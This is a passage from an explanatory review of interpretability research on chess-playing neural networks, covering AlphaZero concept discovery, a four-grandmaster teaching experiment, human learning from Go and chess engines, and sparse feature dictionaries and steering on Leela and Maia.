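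The comparison may also favour AlphaZero's games, because the candidate vectors come from positions in those games and from lines that AlphaZero's search explored. An activation that varies only in human games would very probably receive no weight, so the vectors should resemble AlphaZero's directions whether or not people know the idea. A useful control would extract vectors in the same way from positions in grandmaster games and count how many pass. If a large share did, the 72.9% pass rate would be weak evidence that the concepts are new to people.

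### What the activation ranks measure

Schut and colleagues also offer evidence that M − H isn't empty. They took 17,184 positions from each source and computed the rank of each table of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all its rows. For example, a table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because one row is a multiple of the other. They informally treat the rank as a stand-in for the number of concepts.

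| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the trunk) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy layer) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than human games in layers 19 and 23, by 412 and 227 directions, or about 5% and 3%. The researchers took this as a sign that these two layers hold concepts missing from human games, so they looked for new concepts there.

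AlphaZero's network produced every number in the table, so the "human" column shows how AlphaZero represents positions that people reached, not what those people understood. This can cause errors in both directions. Grandmasters may know an idea well but rarely get to use it because their opponents avoid it, so it would look missing from H. Two players may also stumble into a position that illustrates an idea neither of them has noticed, and because AlphaZero's activations would still reflect the idea, it would look like part of H.

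Rank also increases with variety. A collection of random legal positions, with pieces placed in ways no player would choose, might well have a higher rank than either set of games without containing more chess knowledge. Schut and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that AlphaZero's games aren't more varied to begin with because the input has almost the same rank for both sources. But the input rank is probably too crude to show a difference. A single board has 12 piece grids of 64 squares, minus 32 entries for squares where pawns can never stand, so its rank can be at most 736, and both sources are already close to that limit. Two collections could use the same squares but combine the pieces very differently, and layer 19 responds to combinations.

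A higher rank also doesn't show that AlphaZero's games contain everything in the human games plus something extra. In layer 19 the two ranks add up to 16,126, less than the layer's 16,384 dimensions, so the two sets of directions could be identical apart from the additional 412, or they could in principle have nothing in common. The novelty score handles this better because it compares the directions themselves.

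The rank gap is good evidence that AlphaZero reaches positions which its network represents somewhat differently from those in grandmaster games. Since AlphaZero plays better than grandmasters, some of that difference may well reflect ideas they lack, but the measurement can't separate those ideas from differences in style or choice of opening. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging what is novel to a human is partly subjective, which is one reason they wanted a numerical measure. They also tested people directly by giving puzzles to four grandmasters, who all solved more of them after studying AlphaZero's moves.

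### Concepts the method can miss or mix together

Schut and colleagues say that they found only a subset of the possible concepts, because they looked for linear and sparse vectors. Their method would miss a concept that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Sparsity may be especially limiting at the end of the trunk, where the sparse probes of 2021 became less accurate at detecting threats and material.

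DeepMind's 2024 chess transformer shows a similar pattern. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, whose representations they describe as alien. The late layers are therefore a sensible place to look for unfamiliar concepts, but a concept that a probe can't read may still be familiar to people. Lomasov and colleagues also note that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess positions, so it isn't known whether the vectors would work in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

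The method also looks for one concept behind each plan, though Schut and colleagues concede that a plan may involve several. For example, Qc1 might free a rook, guard a weak square and prepare a queenside advance. A single vector fitted to that plan would mix the three ideas, and its prototypes might share only one of them.

The vectors may also partly reflect calculation, which the researchers wanted to set aside, because the preferred lines come from the search. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, examines one of the published puzzles, in which AlphaZero provokes a pawn to advance to h6 and can later sacrifice its queen. White is better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6 and much worse if it is still on h7. A strong player might know every idea involved and still miss the move by overlooking one step in the variation. A vector extracted from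 such a line may represent the result of the calculation rather than an idea that someone could apply in other positions.

Finally, the method doesn't produce descriptions of the concepts it finds. To interpret a vector, Schut and colleagues fit a graph that links it to known concepts. The concept behind the h6 puzzle has links to White's space advantage and to recapturing pieces, both familiar to any club player. They argue that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, because the words come from those ideas, and that a truly new concept might need a new term. This is a fair point, but it means a familiar-sounding description can never count against a claim of novelty. The researchers published the prototypes from the grandmaster experiment, but outsiders can't recompute the vectors or the novelty scores without access to AlphaZero.

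## What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts

Schut and colleagues chose the final concepts with two filters that didn't involve people. To find out whether people could learn the concepts, they gave puzzles to four of the world's best players, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles.

### Four players, three phases

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut and colleagues name in the preprint's acknowledgements. Kramnik, a former world champion, analysed the matches between AlphaZero's checkpoints. Hou has won the women's world championship, Vachier-Lagrave has won the world blitz title, and Gukesh became world champion in December 2024, after the experiment. Schut and colleagues published the players' scores without names.

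The players studied 13 concepts in all, three or four each, with no overlap between players. In phase 1, the player saw four puzzles per concept, chose a move in each and wrote down the reasoning. In phase 2, the player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuation and some variations from its search. Phase 3 repeated the format of phase 1 with four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random.

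The only teaching the grandmasters received was AlphaZero's calculations. They got no explanation in words, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles, but they usually name the theme. The researchers left out explanations because generated ones could be wrong or misleading.

The players worked at home and had two hours for phase 1, one for phase 2 and two for phase 3. With 12 puzzles in each phase, that is ten minutes to solve a puzzle and five to study its solution. Schut and colleagues say each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the phase 1 puzzles twice, since phase 2 reuses them. Each player saw 24 or 32 different puzzles.

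### The scores

All four players did better in phase 3. The counts below come from the published article, except for the last row, which totals the others.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +1 |
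| All four (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +11 |

The last player's result is uncertain. The preprint gives 44% for phase 3, and the published table gives a gain of 6 percentage points. Both figures fit 7 of 16 puzzles, not 7 of 15. With 16 puzzles, the total would be 24 of 52, or 46%.

The pooled gain is about 22 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 40 points if every puzzle were an independent trial, but it is only a rough guide because some puzzles share a player or a concept. Almost half of the gain comes from the first player, who started at zero and couldn't do worse. The other three together went from 13 of 40 puzzles correct to 19 of 39, and the interval for their gain includes zero.

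Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero, but the true figure must be larger. The changes are whole numbers of puzzles, and the least varied set that fits the counts and the average has five gains of two, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. That set has a standard error of about 0.32, so the average is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still significant by the usual standard, but a simpler test is borderline. If performance on each of the ten concepts that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise on at least eight of them about 5% of the time.

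Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. The players probably got better at these puzzles, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain from these results.

### What else could have raised the scores

Even if the players' improvement was real, it might not have come from learning the concepts. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much they would have improved after studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. In the earlier test on weaker networks, training on prototypes also improved play on random positions, and the grandmasters' gains could have been similarly general.

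Phase 2 may have taught the players what kind of answer to expect. Suppose a player narrows each puzzle down to three plausible moves, and the most natural one is always wrong. Choosing at random would score 33%. After seeing AlphaZero reject the natural move in a dozen solutions, the player could rule it out and score 50% without learning any concept. That gain of 17 points isn't far from the one the researchers measured. They acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, but reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't show how much priming matters. Ordinary practice with the format could also have helped.

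Each player studied different concepts, so the four could have served as controls for each other. In phase 3, each could also have solved puzzles from a concept that only another player had studied. If scores rose just as much on those puzzles, the cause would be a general change in approach. The extra puzzles would have lengthened the experiment, and the researchers were already trying not to overburden the participants.

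The puzzles also differed between phases, and with only four per concept before and four after, one set could be easier by chance. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias towards easier puzzles in phase 3 but can't guarantee equal difficulty in such small sets.

The answer key was AlphaZero's own move, so the study measured agreement with AlphaZero. This is usually a good standard because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but a player who found an equally good alternative would have scored nothing. According to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning also counted as wrong. This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it makes the score depend on how a grader interprets a written explanation. A grader who knew whether an answer came from before or after the teaching could have favored one set of answers. A second score, based on how much each move worsened the position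 according to a strong engine, would have avoided this problem and shown whether the players' moves had become better or only more like AlphaZero's.

### Provoking a pawn

The best-documented concept is the one behind the h6 puzzle from the previous section. The player who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. This result alone is weak evidence, because someone with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two of four about a quarter of the time.

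In the puzzle, White has to find a good square for a bishop on move 9. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which puts the bishop on e3, near the centre, as chess books recommend. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead, and its main line continues as follows. (Three dots after a number mark a move by Black.)

| Move | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 | White's bishop goes to g5, next to Black's side of the board |
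| 9...h6 | Black advances a pawn to chase the bishop away |
| 10.Be3 | The bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster chose |
| 10...O-O | Black castles, which moves the king towards the corner, to g8 |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | White's knight takes a knight, and a pawn takes it back |
| 12.Qxd4 | White's queen takes that pawn |
| 12...Ng4 | Black's other knight steps aside, and the bishop behind it now attacks the queen |
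| 13.hxg4 | White ignores the attack and takes the knight with a pawn |
| 13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4 | Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes it back |

After 10.Be3 the position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn has moved from h7 to h6. White has in effect given Black a free move, which would normally help Black. Here it does harm, because pawns can't move backwards. Black's king would protect the pawn on h7 but can't protect it on h6, and the bishop that does protect it there comes off the board on move 14. White's capture on move 13 also moves White's own pawn off the h-file, where it would have blocked an attack.

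Conventionally, a queen is worth nine pawns, and a bishop and a knight are worth three each. White also wins a pawn on move 12, so the sacrifice gives up about two pawns' worth of material. In return, White's bishop points at the squares around Black's king, and Black has nothing left to oppose it. If the pawn were on h7, White would be losing.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* adds a more practical reason for 9.Bg5. After the natural 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn with a good game. That advance is less effective with Black's pawn already on h6. A player could therefore choose 9.Bg5 for ordinary positional reasons without foreseeing the queen sacrifice.

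The second published puzzle for this concept looks quite different. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that defends a pawn and stops a black knight from reaching a strong square. Five moves later it advances a pawn to b4 and lets Black's queen capture it with check. The pawn helped shelter White's king on b1, so most players would hesitate to give it up. After further sacrifices White is better. The grandmaster missed this solution too, and after seeing it praised 21.Qd2 as useful but called the b4 advance "not natural".

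Both plans begin with a quiet move and include a sacrifice that only helps later. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what exactly the two positions have in common. If a player can't tell what connects the examples either, the improvement from none to two out of four may come from something broader, such as taking quiet moves more seriously.

### Giving up material for space

The players had less success with a concept that involves giving up material for space. Space is the territory behind a side's advanced pawns, where its own pieces can move freely and the opponent's can't easily settle. Two of the preprint's examples are the pawn moves 33.g4, on White's right-hand side of the board, and 18.a4, on the left edge. Both take squares away from Black's pieces and can't be undone.

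Experienced players know that a pawn can be worth giving up for a freer position, and Sadler and Regan's 2019 book had already drawn attention to AlphaZero's advances on the edges of the board. The hard part is probably judging when the extra space is worth a pawn. In the 9.Bg5 line, a player can follow the moves to the end and see why the pawn's position matters. The value of extra space may emerge only after 20 more moves, so a player can learn little from a short variation. This is an interpretation, though, and four puzzles could easily have gone badly by chance.

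The researchers mention other possible reasons for poor results, including harder puzzles and "overthinking". A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may distrust a good natural move, so priming could have lowered some scores as well as raised others.

### Why AlphaZero's choices look unnatural

Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in which principles they expect to matter in a position. Grandmasters have learned that material, king safety and central control usually come first, and they look for moves that follow those priorities. AlphaZero formed its own associations through self-play. It gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. This difference fits the grandmaster's choice of 9.Be3 and reluctance to weaken the king with b4.

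Competition also affects how people play. Players have limited time and energy, so it makes sense for them to prefer positions they can handle under pressure, and they know that their opponents get tired and make mistakes. These considerations don't affect AlphaZero, which searches for the best result against strong replies. The preprint illustrates the difference with a forced draw, a sequence of moves that leads to a draw whatever the opponent does. If no better result is available against perfect play, AlphaZero loses nothing by choosing the draw, while a person might keep the game complicated and hope for an error.

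The researchers offer these explanations as speculation. Time pressure can't directly explain the missed puzzles, since the players had about ten minutes for each, but tournament habits may carry over. The assumption about opponents also affects the scoring. If a grandmaster chose a move to give a human opponent difficult problems, it would count as wrong even if it was the better choice in a real game.

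### New ideas or familiar ones in new places

The grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new", but their other remarks suggest less novelty. They called one solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", which is how a player might describe a familiar idea in an unexpected place. Schut and colleagues similarly note that the idea in the 9.Bg5 puzzle, provoking a weakness, is well known.

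*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests that the players knew the ideas but failed to calculate far enough. That would explain the low scores in phase 1, but it explains the gains in phase 3 less easily, because an hour with AlphaZero's solutions is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate better. An hour could change which moves a player bothers to calculate, though. A grandmaster who would have dismissed 9.Bg5 as pointless might now spend a few minutes on it and find the rest unaided.

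On this account, the players learned that certain familiar moves deserve attention in more positions than they had thought. That is useful and still counts as superhuman knowledge under the researchers' definition, but it is much less than a concept that chess players had never imagined. A test could give players a list of five candidate moves that includes AlphaZero's, without any teaching. If their scores matched those in phase 3, the difficulty would be noticing the move rather than understanding it.

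The four players were also already familiar with AlphaZero's style. Its games had been public for years, and Kramnik had studied its play closely in his work with McGrath and colleagues. Some of its ideas may already have been part of human chess before the test.

Because the puzzles are public, other researchers could repeat the experiment without access to AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't rescore the original results.

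### What players have learned from superhuman programs

There is much more evidence on whether people learn from superhuman programs in general, especially in Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice, and counted a smaller difference as a better decision. This required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

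Shin and colleagues found that professionals began making significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that had not appeared before in the record became more common and became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to leave tradition behind and explore. But a move copied from a program would also count as new the first time a person played it, so the result could reflect either exploration or imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices far more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available, and proposes copying as a hypothesis.

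Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, summarise two further studies of Go. In the first, Choi and co-workers found that decision quality was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The second study, also led by Shin, compared Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, with players who did. Only those with access improved significantly. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although military service may also have left less time for practice.

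Chess looks different. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, played by the top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20, the top 20 over 65, and their opponents. They compared the moves with the choices of Stockfish 16. Top players improved fairly steadily over most of the period, and the young players improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. Neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players by 2021. (The article's introduction claims a marked improvement in the late 2010s, but its own results show a plateau in the early 2010s and a decline towards the end of the decade.)

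The two games may differ because superhuman programs appeared suddenly in Go, and by a wide margin, while chess players had owned engines at least as strong as the world's best players since the mid-2000s. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. In chess, neural networks improved a tool that players already had. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, but a change of style does not necessarily bring a measurable gain in accuracy.

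None of these studies tests concept-based teaching. Go professionals could use a program to analyze any position, as often as they liked, while the four grandmasters had an hour with a fixed set of solutions. A direct comparison would give one group puzzles sorted by AlphaZero's concepts and another group the same time with an ordinary engine. The chess data can't substitute for this comparison, partly because Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game, so their analysis would have missed an idea like 9.Bg5.

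## Chess transformers from 2024 to 2026 and the move to sparse features

Schut and colleagues' method can find a concept that nobody has named beforehand, but it gives one vector per plan and no description of what the vector means. Since 2024, several groups have tried to list all the concepts in a chess network at once. They train a second network on the chess network's activations to produce a large dictionary of features, then work out what the features mean.

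### Why researchers don't read neurons directly

The simplest approach is to check which positions strongly activate each neuron in a layer. This usually works badly because a single neuron often mixes several ideas. It might respond to a pinned knight in one position and a passed pawn in another.

Single neurons can be hard to interpret, probably because a network has more ideas to store than neurons. If only a few ideas matter in any one position, the network can give each idea its own direction and let the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons could store three ideas along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron would then change with all three ideas, so it wouldn't represent any single one.

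If a position shows only the second idea, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74). The strengths (0, 2, 0) reproduce these activations, but so do (1, 3, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The first set is correct and has the smaller total.

A sparse autoencoder uses that preference for small totals to find the directions. Ordinary autoencoders compress their input. A sparse one, as *Position* (2025) explains, can have more features than there are activations, as long as only a few are nonzero at a time. In its simplest form it computes

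f = ReLU(W·h + b)
ĥ = D·f + d

Here h is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W, D, b and d to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The penalty is the same kind used on the 2021 probes, but here it limits how many features a position can have. Training uses no chess labels. To name a feature, a person looks at the positions where it is strongest and guesses what they have in common. Because this is a guess, it needs to be checked on other positions.

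### Contrastive autoencoders on Leela

Poupart trained his 2024 dictionary on an older convolutional version of Leela, not on a transformer. It turned 256 activations into 2,048 features, with 73 active on average, and recovered 81% of the variation in the activations.

Each training pair had one position from a good line (+) and one from a worse line (−). An extra term in the loss, summed over the features, separated the common features, c, from the distinguishing ones, d:

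|c⁺ − c⁻| + |d⁺ · d⁻|

If a common feature has strength 3 in one line and 2 in the other, the penalty is 1. A distinguishing feature with the same strengths gets a penalty of 6, but there is no penalty if its strength is zero in either line.

The split between common and distinguishing features didn't work very well. Both kinds were about equally poor at separating good lines from bad ones, and Poupart's text and table are inconsistent about which did better. Of the common features, 153 were almost never active, and 119 of the distinguishing features were active more than 10% of the time.

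Poupart picked his examples by hand. One feature seems to mark safe squares for the king and pieces that need protection, and another seems to mark threats by a rook. Others only mark the square a1, or respond to a single line of play and act as a lookup table. He did not change any features to see whether Leela's moves would change, so the study shows at most that the activations contain these ideas.

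### From stored numbers to steps in a computation

An autoencoder describes what a layer holds, but not how the network produced it. Each transformer layer has an attention part, in which each square collects information from other squares, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each square on its own. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using only a few features at a time, so each feature stands for a small step that reads one direction in the input and writes another to the output.

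Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human players' moves with 57.1% accuracy. In a cross-layer transcoder, features found in one layer can also help predict the output of the next. Limited computing power restricted them to the fourth and fifth of the model's eight layers. The transcoder had 8,192 features and a mean squared error of 1.6%. They scaled the outputs to a variance of one, so the features should account for about 98% of the variation. They also report a sparsity of 0.90. If that is the share of inactive features, about 800 were active on each square, which would make the output easy to reconstruct but hard for a person to interpret.

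Maia-3 and Leela's transformers use one token per square, so researchers can see which square a feature is active on. Monroe and colleagues found that some features made no sense from the positions alone but became clear once the active squares were marked. Many matched forks and pins and were active on the squares involved. To avoid cherry-picking, they annotated the first 20 features from each of two layers, since the order of features is arbitrary. However, they chose those layers because early checks suggested they were the easiest to interpret. They call the results preliminary and did not test the features with exact rules or interventions. Maia-3 learned from human games, so finding human tactics in it is less surprising than finding them in Leela would be.

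### A sparse copy of Leela

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues built sparse replacements for both the MLP and the attention part of every layer in BT4, the Leela transformer whose policy head plays at master strength. BT4 has 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square.

Their transcoders don't use a penalty. They keep the 30 largest features on each square and set the rest to zero:

f = Top-30(W·x + b)
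ŷ = D·f + d

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the predicted output. For attention they used a method called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. The strength of a Lorsa feature on square i is a sum over all 64 squares:

fᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w·xⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from square i to square j, and w·xⱼ is the single number the feature takes from square j. Because the feature's strength is a sum over squares, researchers can see how much each square contributed. If a feature has strength 2.0 on h7 and 1.8 of that comes from d3, it is mostly carrying information from d3 to h7.

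Each of the 30 substitutes has 16,384 features, for a total of 491,520. Lin and colleagues trained them on 800 million squares, or 12.5 million positions, from games on the website Lichess. Those are human games, so the features would capture little of any idea that matters mainly in positions people don't reach. That limits the method's use for finding knowledge that humans lack.

The copy is far from exact. Every substitute has an error less than 0.3 times as long as the output, and the features explain more than 60% of the variation. The attention substitutes in the middle layers do worst. The two measures can differ a lot because part of a layer's output is the same in nearly every position, and reproducing that part shortens the error without explaining any variation.

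In the experiments below, Lin and colleagues ran the original network and only added or subtracted features, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. But the results can't include the part of the computation that the substitutes miss. Lin and colleagues did not report how well Leela plays with the substitutes in place, which would be the most direct test of the copy.

### Checking features against exact rules

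Chess has exact rules, so Lin and colleagues could check their guesses about what features represent. For each of 21 features, they wrote a rule such as "an enemy piece that one of the player's pawns can capture" and tested it on up to 1,000 activations. Precision is the share of squares where the feature is active that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

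| The feature is active on | Part and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | MLP, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy pieces that the player's pawns can capture | MLP, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | Attention, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate | MLP, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens checkmate next move | MLP, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
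| Squares of the same colour as the one the player's king is on | Attention, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |

The features for simple facts match their rules closely, but the tactical features match theirs less closely. When the feature for a queen's mating threat is active, the threat is present two times in three, but the feature is inactive for nine in ten of these threats.

Lin and colleagues blame the low recall on rules that are too broad. The dictionary may have separate features that each cover part of a rule, for example one for queen mates supported by a bishop and another for mates along the back row. This is plausible, and the feature for the colour of the king's square shows the pattern clearly, since it is always right when active but is active on only a small share of the squares. They could test the explanation by checking whether several features together cover the 90% of cases that a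 single feature misses.

Feature splitting can't explain the low precision, because it would only make a feature more specific. Lin and colleagues say that their test, which treats a feature as active once it passes 10% of its maximum strength, counts weak activations as errors. Raising that cutoff would show whether the false positives are mostly weak activations.

The table also covers 21 of almost half a million features, chosen to illustrate different types, so it shows that readable features exist but not how common they are. Lin and colleagues say that some features remain hard to interpret and that language models still can't label them reliably.

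Broader evidence comes from three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, who scored features and neurons from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP features (transcoder) | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features (Lorsa) | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

This is the best evidence in chess that the dictionaries are easier to interpret than neurons. The players didn't see which squares fed the attention features, so their score may be a little low. The complexity scores are modest, though, which suggests that most of the features represent simple concepts. Lin and colleagues don't report how many features the players rated.

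### Building a pathway by steering

To find out which features affect a move, Lin and colleagues steered them. They changed a layer's activations h according to

h → h + α·(a·W)

where a is the feature's strength and W is the direction it writes. With α = −1 the feature's contribution disappears. With α = −2 the edit removes the contribution and then adds the same amount in the opposite direction.

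To build a pathway for a move, they first removed each active feature in turn, measured how the probability of the move changed, and kept the 200 features with the largest effect. Then, for every pair of these features in different layers, they removed the earlier one, measured how much the later one changed, and kept the link if the change was above 10%. The result is a graph that runs from the board to the move.

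The choice of α = −1 seems reasonable. In 100 positions with ten random features each, the effect on the top move was nearly proportional to α between −2 and 2, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the method removes features one at a time. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may do little, and the pathway will understate the importance of both.

### A mate in one that Leela nearly misses

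In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen on h3, supported by the bishop on d3. BT4's policy head gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture on g7 higher.

White's pawn on g2 has no direct part in the mate, yet removing it from the board lets the network find the mate easily. Lin and colleagues got nearly the same effect by leaving the pawn in place and removing the feature that marks it.

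| Move | Original position | Pawn on g2 taken off the board | Feature for the g2 pawn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, because the edit could be compared with a real change to the board. Like the edits to the chess GPT, this edit concerns where a piece stands, the easiest kind of concept to check.

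The other interventions tried to trace why the network hesitates.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in three features that carry the bishop's control | Qxh7 falls from 28.75% to 23.35% |
| Steer the same three features with α = −2 | Qxh7 falls to 0.7% |
| Copy the feature "an enemy rook defends this square" from g7 to h7 | Qxh7 falls to 9.32% |
| Steer the queen-exchange feature on h3 with α = −2 | Qxh7 rises by 3.62 points |
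| Copy the feature "an enemy rook or queen may check here" from g2 to g7 | fxg7+ falls from 35.78% to 32.58% |

The bishop's support is essential to the mate, yet cutting the link from its square causes a drop of only about five points. Lin and colleagues explain that several layers carry the same information, and the three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, do write in similar directions (similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, against 0.17 for random pairs). The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret because an edit with α = −2 removes the bishop's control and also feeds the network the opposite signal. Lin and colleagues report no random edit of the same size, which would show how much damage such an edit does by itself.

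The rook experiment is more convincing. The copied strength is one the network had computed itself on a nearby square, and the later features respond sensibly. The feature for a queen's target on h7 drops to zero and the one for a queen's checkmate there falls by 31.5%, as they should if the pawn on h7 has a defender. (The published rule for the rook feature mentions a knight instead of a rook, probably by mistake.)

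Lin and colleagues propose that the g2 pawn makes the queen on h3 look protected and White's position look stable, which biases the network towards cautious moves. They call this "defensive fixation". The links they tested explain only a little of the effect. Removing the pawn feature raises the mate by 62 points, while steering the queen-exchange feature raises it by less than four. Removing the pawn feature also weakens the queen-exchange feature by 37%, a much smaller change than the steering edit. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, that 37% change would be worth about 0.7 points. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore come through links that nobody has identified.

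The position is also unusual. BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles without search, along with 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five. The example therefore explains a rare mistake, which may arise differently from the network's normal play.

Lin and colleagues also traced several positions that BT4 gets right. In one, a knight sacrifice leads to mate on the next move, and the pathway includes features for the rook that delivers mate. This agrees with *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which found that Leela's network represents future moves of a winning line. In another, the knight move Ne5 is the only way to keep White's advantage, and BT4 gives it 42.7%. The pathway includes features for opening a file for the rook and for a later queen check on f7. These interpretations are plausible, but the researchers tested them less thoroughly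 than the mate in one, and a strong player can usually find a plausible explanation for a good move.

### Whether the network considers moves in parallel

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, whereas random sets would share fewer than one. When the two moves start from the same square, the overlap rises to 13.7%, or about 24 features.

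They conclude that the network works on different moves in parallel. The data fit this, but the architecture already makes such results likely. BT4 scores each move from the activations on only two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it reaches, so moves with different squares will tend to depend on different features. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that the influential features gather on these two squares in the last layers.

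The lowest overlap, 1.63%, comes from positions where the network is confident, which Lin and colleagues define as a gap of at least 80 percentage points between the probabilities of the two moves. The second move's probability is therefore at most 10%. They warn that pathways are noisier for moves below 25%, so the low overlap may partly reflect noise.

### Solutions that the last layers override

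One position isn't enough to establish that Leela's network is too cautious, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found the same tendency in a smaller Leela transformer across thousands of positions. The researchers passed each layer's activations directly to the policy head, skipping the later layers, to get the network's preferred move at every depth.

Playing strength rises slowly at first and then quickly as layers are added. In a tournament between these cut-off versions, the version with only the first layer scored 609 Elo, the version with 12 of the 15 layers scored 1,117, and the full network scored 2,268.

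In many puzzles, a middle layer of Leela's network ranks the correct move first and the final layer does not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network plays a quiet move in 68.3%. The network's value head gives the position after the correct move a higher value in 97.0%. The training method does not explain the errors either, because the search that generates Leela's training data put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move when the researchers ran it on these puzzles.

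To see what the late layers change, the researchers used Stockfish 8's scoring terms to calculate how much each layer's preferred moves would improve concepts such as the safety of the player's own king. Early and middle layers favour attacking moves, and later layers put more weight on safety. The researchers then steered the network against this shift. The best edit, at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats.

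The researchers chose the strength of each edit on half of 10,000 ordinary puzzles and tested it on the other half. The share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, far above the result for random directions. With the best strength on all the puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports Lin and colleagues' reading of the mate in one better than their own interventions do, because it covers many positions and includes the random control. It still doesn't show how the late layers make the network play cautiously. The edit is half as long as the activations, and with it the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The edit seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps with puzzles because they usually reward sacrifices,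 but the caution may be useful in ordinary games.

### Do human concepts fade with depth?

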